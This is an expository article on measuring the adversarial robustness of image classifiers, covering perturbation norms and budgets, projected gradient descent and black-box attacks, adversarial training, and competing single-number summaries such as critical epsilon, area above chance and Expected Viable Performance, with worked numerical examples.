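# Evaluating the robustness of image classifiers: matched attack budgets and the meaning of a critical perturbation threshold

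## Adversarial perturbations, budgets and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture to which somebody has made a small, deliberate change so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still see the same thing. To measure how well a classifier resists such changes, researchers limit the size of the change and search for the most damaging one within that limit. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the classifier still labels correctly. It depends on how researchers measure the size of a change, how large a change they allow, and how thoroughly they search.

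The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with revealing adversarial examples in deep neural networks and coining the term. The best-known illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and is reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). It shows a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a network for classifying images from the large labelled collection ImageNet, labels "gibbon" once a faint pattern is added. An ordinary digital photograph stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The pattern changed these numbers by about 1, the smallest possible step, so a pixel of (120, 64, 200) might become (121, 63, 201).

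Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies the input $x$ by weights $w$ and sums the products. A perturbation $\eta$ changes that sum by $w^\top \eta$. If every entry of $\eta$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and one of 224 by 224 has 150,528, so the sum can change a lot even when no single input changes noticeably.

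### Measuring the size of a change

Most papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so one step in the original format becomes 1/255. The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of $d$ small numbers, one per pixel value, and a norm measures the size of that list as a single number. Four norms are in common use, and the table applies them to two changes to an image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes.

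| Norm | What it measures | Every value moves by 8/255 | One value moves by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values that change | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 0.5 |

The two norms rank these changes differently. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 just allows the uniform change but excludes the single-value change, which is 16 times too large. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 just allows the single-value change but excludes the uniform one. A figure like "ε = 0.5" is therefore meaningless without the norm. The ℓ2 size of the uniform change also grows with resolution, from 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image to about 12.2 on a 224-by-224 photograph.

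The perturbation budget, ε, is the limit on the size of a perturbation. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) define the threat model by the set of perturbations the attacker may use, $\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$. They also assume the attacker knows everything about the network (the "white-box" setting).

### Robust accuracy as an average of worst cases

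For a classifier $f$ and $N$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, robust accuracy at budget ε is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big],$$

where $x_i+\delta$ must remain a valid image. The bracket is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum makes the score for an image a worst case: one harmful $\delta$ anywhere within the budget sets it to 0, however many harmless ones surround it. The average runs over all test images, including those the classifier already gets wrong, so at ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary ("clean") accuracy.

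Nobody can compute that minimum by trying every $\delta$, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard for norm balls even with a single-layer network. In practice, researchers run an attack, which searches for a $\delta$ that causes an error. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but a poor search can miss errors that exist, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Methods of proof give lower bounds, which are often far below the true value.

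Papers on attacks usually report the attack success rate instead, which depends on which images are counted in the denominator. One CIFAR-10 network, discussed below, has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which falls to 45.8% under attack. Its error rate under attack is 54.2% over all test images, while the attack success rate is 47.5% over the images it classified correctly before the attack.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

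Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the centre of both their tests and their training method. It is a fixed-budget attack: it looks for an error within a given ε. It works through the loss $L$, a number that is low when the network gives the right label confidently and rises as the network goes wrong. Training changes the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to raise it:

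$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Their CIFAR-10 experiments used an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8 and a step size of α = 2, both on the 0–255 scale. This budget allows a pixel value of 120 to move between 112 and 128.

1. Start from a random point within the budget. The 120 becomes, say, 123.
2. Run the image forward through the network to get the loss, then run the calculation backward to get the gradient, which gives the direction of rising loss for every pixel value.
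3. Move every value by α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts. If it is positive for this pixel, 123 becomes 125.
4. Project: return any value that has left the allowed range to its nearest edge.
5. Go back to step 2. With the same sign, the pixel goes to 127 and then to 129, which the projection $\Pi$ pulls back to 128.

The attack stops after a set number of rounds and succeeds if the network's label is then wrong. An ℓ2 version runs the same loop but steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and projects by shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

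The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, points out that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest or most damaging change.

To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Their evidence concerned their own networks, and PGD was less reliable as a general-purpose test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with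 an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to badly chosen step sizes and to the loss function. Their replacement, AutoAttack, gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of the more than 50 models they tested.

### Searching for the smallest change instead

An attacker wants to cause a large error with a small perturbation, but these goals conflict. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) classify attacks by which goal they treat as a constraint. Fixed-budget attacks maximise the error within a limit on perturbation size, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

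Szegedy and colleagues' original method, called L-BFGS after the optimiser it uses, is a minimum-norm attack. It minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a chosen wrong label, and it adjusts the weighting to make the perturbation smaller.

The attack returns a distance for each image, which is an upper bound on the image's critical ε, the largest budget at which no allowed change causes an error. Suppose the distances for five images are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, where 0 means the classifier got the unmodified image wrong. Estimated robust accuracy is then 60% at ε = 0.3 and 40% at ε = 0.5, and the same five distances give the estimate for any other ε. A PGD run at ε = 0.5 would have given only the 40% figure.

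### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

PGD needs gradients, so it requires a copy of the network. Someone attacking a classifier over the internet doesn't have a copy and needs a black-box attack instead. Black-box attacks differ in the information they use.

A score-based attacker sends in an image and gets back the classifier's score for every class. The attacker can use these scores to tell whether a small change has brought the image closer to being misclassified. Square Attack, the score-based attack that RobustBench uses, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help.

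A decision-based (or "hard-label") attacker sees only the classifier's predicted label. Until that label changes, the attacker can't tell whether it is making progress, so these attacks work by locating the boundary where the label changes. Croce and colleagues call one such attack, RayS, the state of the art among hard-label attacks, but they found that the robust accuracies on its leaderboard tend to be too high.

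A transfer attacker doesn't need to send the target any trial images. Instead, the attacker trains a substitute network, uses PGD or a similar method to create images that fool it, and then tries those images on the target. How well the attack works depends on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD at ε = 8. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% with examples from a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% with examples from a copy trained only on ordinary images.

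### Adversarial training

The most successful way to make a classifier robust is to train it on attacks against itself. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed fast-gradient-sign examples into the training of a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

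in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. For each batch of images they ran PGD against the current network, then updated the weights on the perturbed images. The strength of the inner attack mattered: with a large ε, networks that trained against the one-step method learned to handle its narrow range of examples and had no resistance to PGD. Size mattered too, since small networks under PGD training gave up and predicted the same class for everything. Even the large one paid for its robustness, with clean accuracy of 87.3% against 95.2% after ordinary training. The training also requires somebody to pick an ε in advance.

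### Three budgets

The perturbation budget limits what the attacker may do to the image. It puts no limit on effort. The computation budget does that for white-box attacks, as the number of forward and backward passes through the network per image, and the query limit does it for black-box attacks, as the number of times the attacker may ask for an output. (Cinà and colleagues also call a forward or backward pass a "query", which invites confusion, since a black-box attacker never gets a backward pass.)

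Mądry and colleagues' results for one MNIST network at one perturbation budget, ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞, are a simple example. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass.

| PGD steps | Restarts | Passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 89.3% |

The network and the permitted change are the same in every row. On CIFAR-10, much less extra computation produced a gap about as large, with accuracy falling from 50.0% after seven steps to 45.8% after twenty. A researcher who gave a new attack twenty steps and an old one seven could easily misattribute those four points to a better algorithm. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe the same problem in the current literature, where some attacks restart or tune their settings internally and so use more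 passes than their nominal step count would require.

The query limit can also vary while ε is fixed. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on one defence with 30 random restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. MadryLab, Mądry's research group, instead kept computation fixed at 20 steps of PGD and varied ε, measuring a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 53.49% for 8/255 and 18.13% for 16/255.

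### The robustness curve

True robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation a smaller one allows. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, which AttackBench calls a security evaluation curve. It starts at clean accuracy, where ε = 0. MadryLab reports figures for three CIFAR-10 networks under 20-step PGD in ℓ2, enough to sketch a curve for each.

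| ε in the test | Ordinary training | Trained at ε = 0.5 | Trained at ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% | 81.62% |
| 0.25 | 8.66% | 82.34% | 75.53% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 70.17% | 68.63% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 40.47% | 52.72% |
| 2.0 | 0.00% | 5.23% | 18.59% |

The curve for ordinary training starts highest and drops almost straight down. The curves for the two adversarially trained networks start lower, descend gradually, and cross somewhere between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.0, so which of these two networks is more robust depends on whether they are tested at 0.5 or 1.0. Each curve also gives a population threshold, the ε at which robust accuracy falls below a chosen level. For a level of 50%, the threshold is between 0.5 and 1.0 for the network trained at 0.5 and a little above 1.0 for the other adversarially trained network.

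For large ℓ∞ budgets, robust accuracy can be determined without running an attack. Mądry and colleagues observe that once every pixel value may change by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, on which no classifier can tell the classes apart. High measured accuracy beyond that point therefore indicates that the attack is failing. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, having tested only with the fast gradient sign method.

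### Where the customary sizes come from

Most published robust accuracies are measured at one of three perturbation budgets: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

Early papers used a wide range of perturbation sizes. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the smallest sizes by arguing that a classifier has no reason to react to changes finer than 1/255, the smallest step the image format can record. For MNIST they used values up to 0.25, arguing that each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people can easily read the perturbed images. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Alexey Kurakin and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet with ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale.

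The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 appears in a 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. They say that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, then introduce the value as an experimental setting. Their networks became standard targets for new attacks, which gave later authors a reason to keep the same ε. The group's 2019 software library, *robustness*, spread the other two values. Its documentation uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 in the worked training example for CIFAR, and the group released ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255. The 8/255 version classified only 47.91% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, against 62.42% for the 4/255 version, which may have encouraged later authors to keep using 4/255.

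RobustBench then made all three the fixed budgets of its leaderboards. Croce and colleagues say they rely on thresholds from the literature, which earlier researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same throughout the permitted range. That is a reason to think 8/255 is not too large, but not a reason to prefer it to 6/255 or 10/255. The three values are best understood as conventions that make results comparable across papers.

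*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple detection programs spot AutoAttack's altered CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly at that size. It adds that gradient-based attacks seem to become even easier to detect as resolution rises. This objection uses a different criterion from RobustBench's. A perturbation can leave the right label obvious to a person but still be detectable by a program, so 8/255 may be small enough by RobustBench's standard and too large by the paper's.

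## Definitions of a critical threshold and how they disagree

A robustness curve gives a value for every ε, but people comparing classifiers usually want a single number, such as the largest perturbation a model can withstand. For one image, that number is the distance to the nearest error. For a test set, researchers have to combine these distances, and the common ways of doing so can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

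### Critical ε for one image

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, gave an early formal definition. They call a classifier $f$ robust at an image $x$ and a size $\varepsilon$ if every image within ℓ∞ distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same label as $x$. The "pointwise robustness" of $f$ at $x$ is the size at which this first fails:

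$$\rho(f,x)=\inf\{\varepsilon\ge 0 : f \text{ is not robust at } x \text{ and } \varepsilon\}.$$

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues define critical ε as the largest perturbation size at which the image provably keeps its correct label, so that some larger change causes an error. Other papers call it the adversarial radius or the maximum perturbation bound. In theory, critical ε is indistinguishably close to the size of the smallest adversarial change, but in practice the two differ by at least one step of the grid the researchers search. For example, if pixel values must be whole numbers, an image that is safe at 7/255 and unsafe at 8/255 has a critical ε of 7/255, while its smallest adversarial change has size 8/255. This definition allows no harmful changes within the safe range, although some others tolerate rare failures.

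Bastani and colleagues compare the perturbed image's label with the one the classifier gave the original, whether or not that label was correct. A classifier that keeps labeling a certain truck "ship" under large perturbations therefore has a large ρ for that truck. Robust accuracy requires the correct label, so to match it, the critical ε must be 0 for any image the classifier gets wrong before perturbation. Leaving such images out can make a poor model look more robust. If a classifier gets four of five images wrong and has a critical ε of 10 on the fifth, its mean critical ε is 2 over all five images and 10 over the one it got right.

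Bastani and colleagues also separate how often a model fails from how badly. Adversarial frequency is the share of images with an error within a chosen ε,

$$\phi(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr[\rho(f,x)\le\varepsilon],$$

and adversarial severity is the average distance to the nearest error among those images alone,

$$\mu(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}[\rho(f,x)\mid\rho(f,x)\le\varepsilon].$$

A smaller severity μ is worse because smaller changes are enough to fool the classifier. Bastani and colleagues set ε at 20 on the 0–255 scale and tested Network-in-Network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.31% clean accuracy. They measured a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 pixel steps. After further training on adversarial examples, the network still failed on almost as many images, with a frequency of 59.6%, but an attacker needed a somewhat larger change, with a severity of 3.88. They consider frequency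 usually more important, and use severity to compare models with similar frequencies.

### From single images to the curve

An image survives every change of size ε exactly when its critical ε is at least ε. Writing $\varepsilon^*_i$ for the critical ε of image $i$, robust accuracy at any ε above 0 is therefore

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i:\varepsilon^*_i\ge\varepsilon\}\big|.$$

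A full list of the images' critical values gives every point on the robustness curve, but one point isn't enough to recover those values. If 60% of images survive at 8/255, the other 40% might first fail at 7/255 or at 1/255.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed using the whole curve in place of single points, and Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed that different points can rank classifiers differently. They took small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with different methods and attacked them with PGD at three ℓ∞ sizes, all within the range that published papers use. At 1/255 the adversarially trained network was the best, with a robust accuracy of 62%, against 57% for a network trained with Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's provable-defence method. At 4/255 the adversarially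 trained network had 32% and the Wong–Kolter network had 43%. At 8/255 the adversarially trained network had 8%, the lowest of the four networks with any robust training, and the Wong–Kolter network had 27%.

Testing at several perturbation sizes helps, but the results may not hold at the sizes in between. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of sizes with none in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers for which the first classifier is more robust at every size on one list and the second is more robust at every size on the other. Their example is artificial, and real curves cross less often. However, 12 of the 22 conference papers on robustness they reviewed from 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes a fixed budget as the standard way to evaluate a model.

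A fixed ε can also influence training. Risse and colleagues noticed that the curves of two networks, one for MNIST and one for a similar dataset of clothing pictures, change slope near 0.1, the ε used in training. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary only just past the tested perturbation size. Such a network scores well at 0.1 without being much more robust at 0.12.

### Attacks give upper bounds and proofs give lower bounds

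Attacks and proofs bound each image's critical ε, just as they bound robust accuracy. Suppose an attack fools the classifier with a change of 9/255, and a proof shows that no change up to 5/255 can. The image's critical ε is at least 5/255 and below 9/255. The gap remains because the attack may have missed a smaller change that also fools the classifier, or the proof method may have been too weak to rule out errors from changes above 5/255.

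The same reasoning applies to a test set. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) puts true robust accuracy between the share of images that a verifier proves safe and the share that survives attack. If a verifier proves 40 of 100 images safe and an attack breaks 35 others, true robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%. A complete verifier could decide the remaining 25 images, given enough time, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster, incomplete verifiers replace the exact problem with a simpler one, and sometimes fail to prove that a robust image is robust.

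Bastani and colleagues' results show how loose an upper bound can be. They tested LeNet, a small network for reading MNIST digits, at ε = 20 on the 0–255 scale. The fast gradient sign method found an adversarial example for one of the 10,000 test images. Szegedy's L-BFGS method gave an adversarial frequency of 1.32%, while Bastani and colleagues' algorithm gave 7.15% in about the same time per image.

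Their algorithm uses the fact that a network built from rectified linear units (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into 0) is piecewise linear. Each image lies in a region where the whole network behaves as one linear function. Finding the nearest point in that region with a chosen wrong label is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The method tries only the second most likely label and searches only this region, so a nearer error may exist, and the distance it returns is still an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

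A weak attack makes most summaries of robustness look too good because the distances it returns are too long. (AttackBench uses this fact to give attacks an optimality score.) Severity measured with an attack, however, can be wrong in either direction, because it averages only over the failures the attack finds. On LeNet, the stronger algorithm found more than five times as many failures as L-BFGS, yet severity rose from 11.9 to 12.4, which looks like an improvement in robustness. Many of the additional failures were presumably far from the original image.

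Measuring robustness with a weak attack can also exaggerate improvements. After Bastani and colleagues trained LeNet further on L-BFGS examples for two rounds, its adversarial frequency fell from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured with L-BFGS, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with their own algorithm. The network had mostly become robust to the particular examples that L-BFGS finds.

Some methods estimate a lower bound without proving it. The best known is CLEVER, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which uses the rate at which the correct class's lead can shrink as the image changes. If the correct class leads by 2 points and the lead can shrink by at most 10 points per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.2 can overturn it. CLEVER estimates this maximum rate by measuring gradients at random points near the image and extrapolating with extreme value statistics.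 *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) points out that the resulting safe distance can be too large if the output is flat around most points and jumps between them, because the samples can miss the jumps.

In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) checked this on CIFAR-10 by comparing CLEVER with the distances from two attacks. For an ordinarily trained network in ℓ2, the supposed lower bound was above the attack's upper bound on 15.25% of images, even at the most thorough sampling setting, which took 18.55 hours for 500 images. In ℓ∞, a network trained with random image distortions had a mean CLEVER score of 0.0128 and a mean attack distance of 0.0102. An attack distance comes with an actual misclassified image at that distance, so CLEVER is wrong whenever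 its score is higher.

### One pair of models, several winners

Even perfect measurements leave room for disagreement. Take two imaginary classifiers, each tested on the same ten images, and suppose that their critical values are known exactly. In ℓ∞ and in units of 1/255, sorted from smallest to largest, they are:

- Model A: 1, 2, 3, 7, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12
- Model B: 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 9, 14, 20, 30

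Model A has three very fragile images and a cluster of robust ones. Model B has no very fragile images, many moderately robust ones and a few extremely robust ones. The table gives each model's score on the summaries explained in the rest of this section. The chance level is 10% because there are ten classes.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | 70% | 100% | B |
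| Robust accuracy at ε = 8 | 60% | 40% | A |
| Median critical ε | 9 | 7 | A |
| Mean critical ε | 7.4 | 11.1 | B |
| Population threshold, τ = 80% | 3 | 6 | B |
| Population threshold, τ = 50% | 9 | 7 | A |
| Area above chance (ARA) | 6.2 | 8.1 | B |
| Expected Viable Performance, τ = 80% | 2.7 | 5.9 | B |
| Expected Viable Performance, τ = 50% | 6.7 | 6.6 | A |
| Expected Viable Performance, τ = 25% | 7.1 | 8.9 | B |

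Bastani and colleagues' two measures also rank the models in opposite orders. At ε = 8, A fails on 40% of images and B on 60%, so A has the better frequency. But A's failures are at an average distance of 3.25, compared with 6.33 for B, so A has the worse severity. A is the better choice for someone who expects attacks of size 8, and B for someone who expects attacks of size 4.

### Mean and median distance

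Siedel and colleagues argue for the mean distance, because a test at a fixed budget records only success or failure. A classifier that withstands changes just below the tested ε on every image and one that withstands nothing both have a robust accuracy of 0% at that ε, but their mean distances are far apart. The mean also requires no choice of ε or τ. It equals the area under the robustness curve, because each image adds a strip with a height of $1/N$ and a length equal to its critical ε.

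The mean's weakness is that a few very robust images can dominate it. In the example, B's last two images contribute 50 of its total of 111, and without them B's mean would be about 7.6. An extreme case is a classifier that answers "dog" to everything. On a CIFAR-10 test set with equal numbers of each class, it is right 10% of the time, and no perturbation can change that. Pixel values can move by at most 255 steps, so if the correctly classified images get a critical ε of 255 and all others get 0, the mean is 25.5, more than twice B's.

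Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found this problem in published research, in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label, which yields a guaranteed safe radius. Researchers in the field measure progress by the average radius. Sun and colleagues prove that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large, and that it is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy images. They also found that existing training methods had raised the average while making models less robust on hard images. To demonstrate the metric's weakness, they discarded hard images during training, concentrated on easy ones, and reached the best average radius yet on CIFAR-10.

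The mean is also difficult to use in practice because it requires a distance for every image. When neither of Siedel and colleagues' attacks could break an image, they assigned it the largest distance found on any other image. This convention is reasonable, but it affects the mean, and another group might choose a different one.

The median avoids both problems. B's median is the same whether its most robust image has a critical ε of 30 or 300, and an unbroken image can go at the top of the list. The "dog" classifier has a median of 0. However, the median ignores how fragile the weakest images are. Model A's median would be 9 whether its three fragile images had critical values of 0 or 8. If an attacker can choose which image to attack, those three images may matter more than the other seven.

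### The population threshold and ROBY's ratio

Many users begin with the accuracy they need, written τ. The population threshold for that level answers them directly:

$$D_\tau=\inf\{\varepsilon:\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)<\tau\}.$$

For model A and τ = 80%, eight of the ten images must survive. Eight survive at ε = 3, but only seven do beyond that, so $D_{80\%}$ is 3. Similarly, $D_{50\%}$ is 9. The median critical value nearly equals the population threshold at 50%, and thresholds at other levels correspond to other percentiles of the critical values. The population threshold is easy to state and is in the same units as the perturbation.

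But it records only where accuracy crosses τ. Two models can have the same threshold even if one stays at 99% accuracy until that point while the other stays just above τ, or if accuracy then declines gradually in one and collapses in the other. The threshold can also be very sensitive to τ. Lowering τ from 80% to 70% moves A's threshold from 3 to 7, because no image has a critical value between 3 and 7.

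ROBY, a software tool for testing neural networks, turns the threshold into a proportion. Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), start with a range of plausible alterations from $L$ to $U$ and a minimum acceptable accuracy Θ, which plays the role of τ. Robustness is the share of that range in which accuracy is acceptable:

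$$\mathrm{rob}=\frac{1}{U-L}\int_L^U \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{acc}(l)\ge\Theta\big]\,dl.$$

They designed the measure for natural alterations such as blur, zoom and changes in brightness, because adversarial examples may not resemble anything a network meets in real use. Their tool, which Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues (2021) describe in a companion paper, also handles sound and text and lets users define their own alterations. Under natural alterations, accuracy can fall below Θ and then recover. A brightness scale, for instance, runs from too dark to too bright, with the normal image in the middle. A single threshold may not exist in such cases, so it makes sense to add up the ranges where accuracy is acceptable. With Θ at 80%, one MNIST network had a robustness of 65.85% to zooming but only 4.59% to image compression.

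For adversarial perturbations the curve never recovers, so the ratio is $D_\tau/U$ when $L=0$ and the threshold is inside the range. The ratio makes scores comparable across different kinds of alteration, but it depends on the chosen range. With Θ at 50%, A scores 56% and B scores 44% over a range from 0 to 16, but both score 100% if the range stops at 7.

The measured ratio also depends on where the tests are placed. Arcaini and colleagues show an irregular accuracy curve on which ten evenly spaced tests all fall above Θ, giving a robustness of 100% when the true figure is far lower. They therefore place more tests where the curve may cross Θ. On one synthetic curve with a true robustness of 40.00%, their method gave 39.06% with 15 tests, while 50 evenly spaced tests gave 38.8%. The adversarial curve falls steadily, so it has no hidden dips, but it still helps to test most densely near the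 crossing.

### The area above chance

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, wanted a summary that needs neither an ε nor a τ. Their Accuracy-Robustness Area (ARA) is the area between a model's robustness curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 10% when there are ten equally common classes. They measure perturbations by root-mean-square error, the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, so that 1 always means the change from an all-black image to an all-white one. If a curve falls in a roughly straight line, the area is close to that of a triangle:

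$$\mathrm{ARA}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,S\,(A-N),$$

where $A$ is clean accuracy, $N$ is the naive accuracy and $S$ is the perturbation size at which the model has no predictive power left.

Subtracting chance removes the worst fault of the mean, since the "dog" classifier now scores 0. ARA also combines accuracy and robustness in one number. But it still gives equal weight to every perturbation size up to $S$, including sizes that may not matter.

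Woods and colleagues compared their own CIFAR-10 network with one from Mądry's group. Mądry's network had a clean accuracy of 90.9% and lost its predictive power at a perturbation size of about 0.03, for an ARA of 0.0124. Woods and colleagues' network started at 68.4% but lasted until about 0.07, for an ARA of 0.0197, which made it clearly better by this measure. Yet Mądry's network was more accurate at sizes below about 0.013, where the curves cross. On CIFAR-10, 0.013 is an ℓ2 size of about 0.72, well above the customary budget of 0.5, and Woods and colleagues remark that a picture changed by this much would generally be indistinguishable from the original. So the network with the larger ARA was less accurate throughout the range of changes that people typically can't see, and its advantage came from larger ones.

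One response is to compute the area only up to a maximum ε. The Robustness Index in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which concerns cybersecurity classifiers, is the average accuracy under attack between 0 and that maximum. This excludes very large perturbations, but someone must choose the maximum.

### Expected Viable Performance

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) limit the area by accuracy instead. They argue that nobody would use a classifier below some minimum accuracy, so differences below that minimum are irrelevant. Their example is a machine that reads handwriting to sort mail. If an error rate above 5% costs more than the machine saves, accuracies of 60% and 80% are equally useless.

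They begin with the expected usefulness of a system when the perturbation size δ is uncertain. Usefulness equals accuracy $a(\delta)$ when that is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. With no information about which sizes are likely, they treat all sizes up to some large maximum as equally probable. The maximum then only rescales the scores, so they drop it, which leaves

$$\mathrm{EVP}(\tau)=\int_0^{D_\tau}a(\delta)\,d\delta.$$

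Expected Viable Performance (EVP) is the area under the robustness curve up to the population threshold. A model scores higher if it stays viable at larger perturbations or is more accurate while viable. At τ = 50%, Model A has $D_\tau=9$ and an EVP of 6.7. Model B has $D_\tau=7$, but its EVP is almost the same, at 6.6, because it misclassifies fewer images before that point.

The measure can reverse a ranking based on total area. McCoppin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks from MadryLab's library with ℓ2 perturbations and found that, with τ at 70%, the network trained at ε = 0.5 beat networks trained at larger ε. Joining MadryLab's published accuracies, given in the previous section, with straight lines provides a rough check. The area under the curve up to ε = 2 is about 0.91 for the network trained at 0.5 and 1.04 for the one trained at 1.0. If only the part with accuracy of at least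 70% counts, the areas are about 0.41 and 0.34. The network trained at 1.0 gains most of its extra area at accuracies below 70%, which a user with this τ would reject.

Which network has the highest EVP depends on τ. In McCoppin and colleagues' comparison of four CIFAR-10 networks, the ordinarily trained one had the highest EVP when τ was above about 95%. Between 85% and 95%, the network trained at perturbation size 0.25 was best, and as τ fell further, the best network was one trained at a successively larger size. This is partly because a network's clean accuracy can already be below τ. MadryLab's network trained at 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 90.83%, so its EVP at τ = 95% is 0.

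For users without a figure of their own, McCoppin and colleagues offer a default. It borrows Cohen's $d$, a statistical measure that expresses a difference in standard deviations. A classifier that guesses among $C$ classes is right with probability $1/C$, and the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result is $\sqrt{(1/C)(1-1/C)}$. The default puts τ at $d$ standard deviations above chance:

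$$\tau=\frac{1}{C}+d\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)}.$$

For ten classes and $d=0.5$, this gives 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25.

| Number of classes | Default τ at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% |

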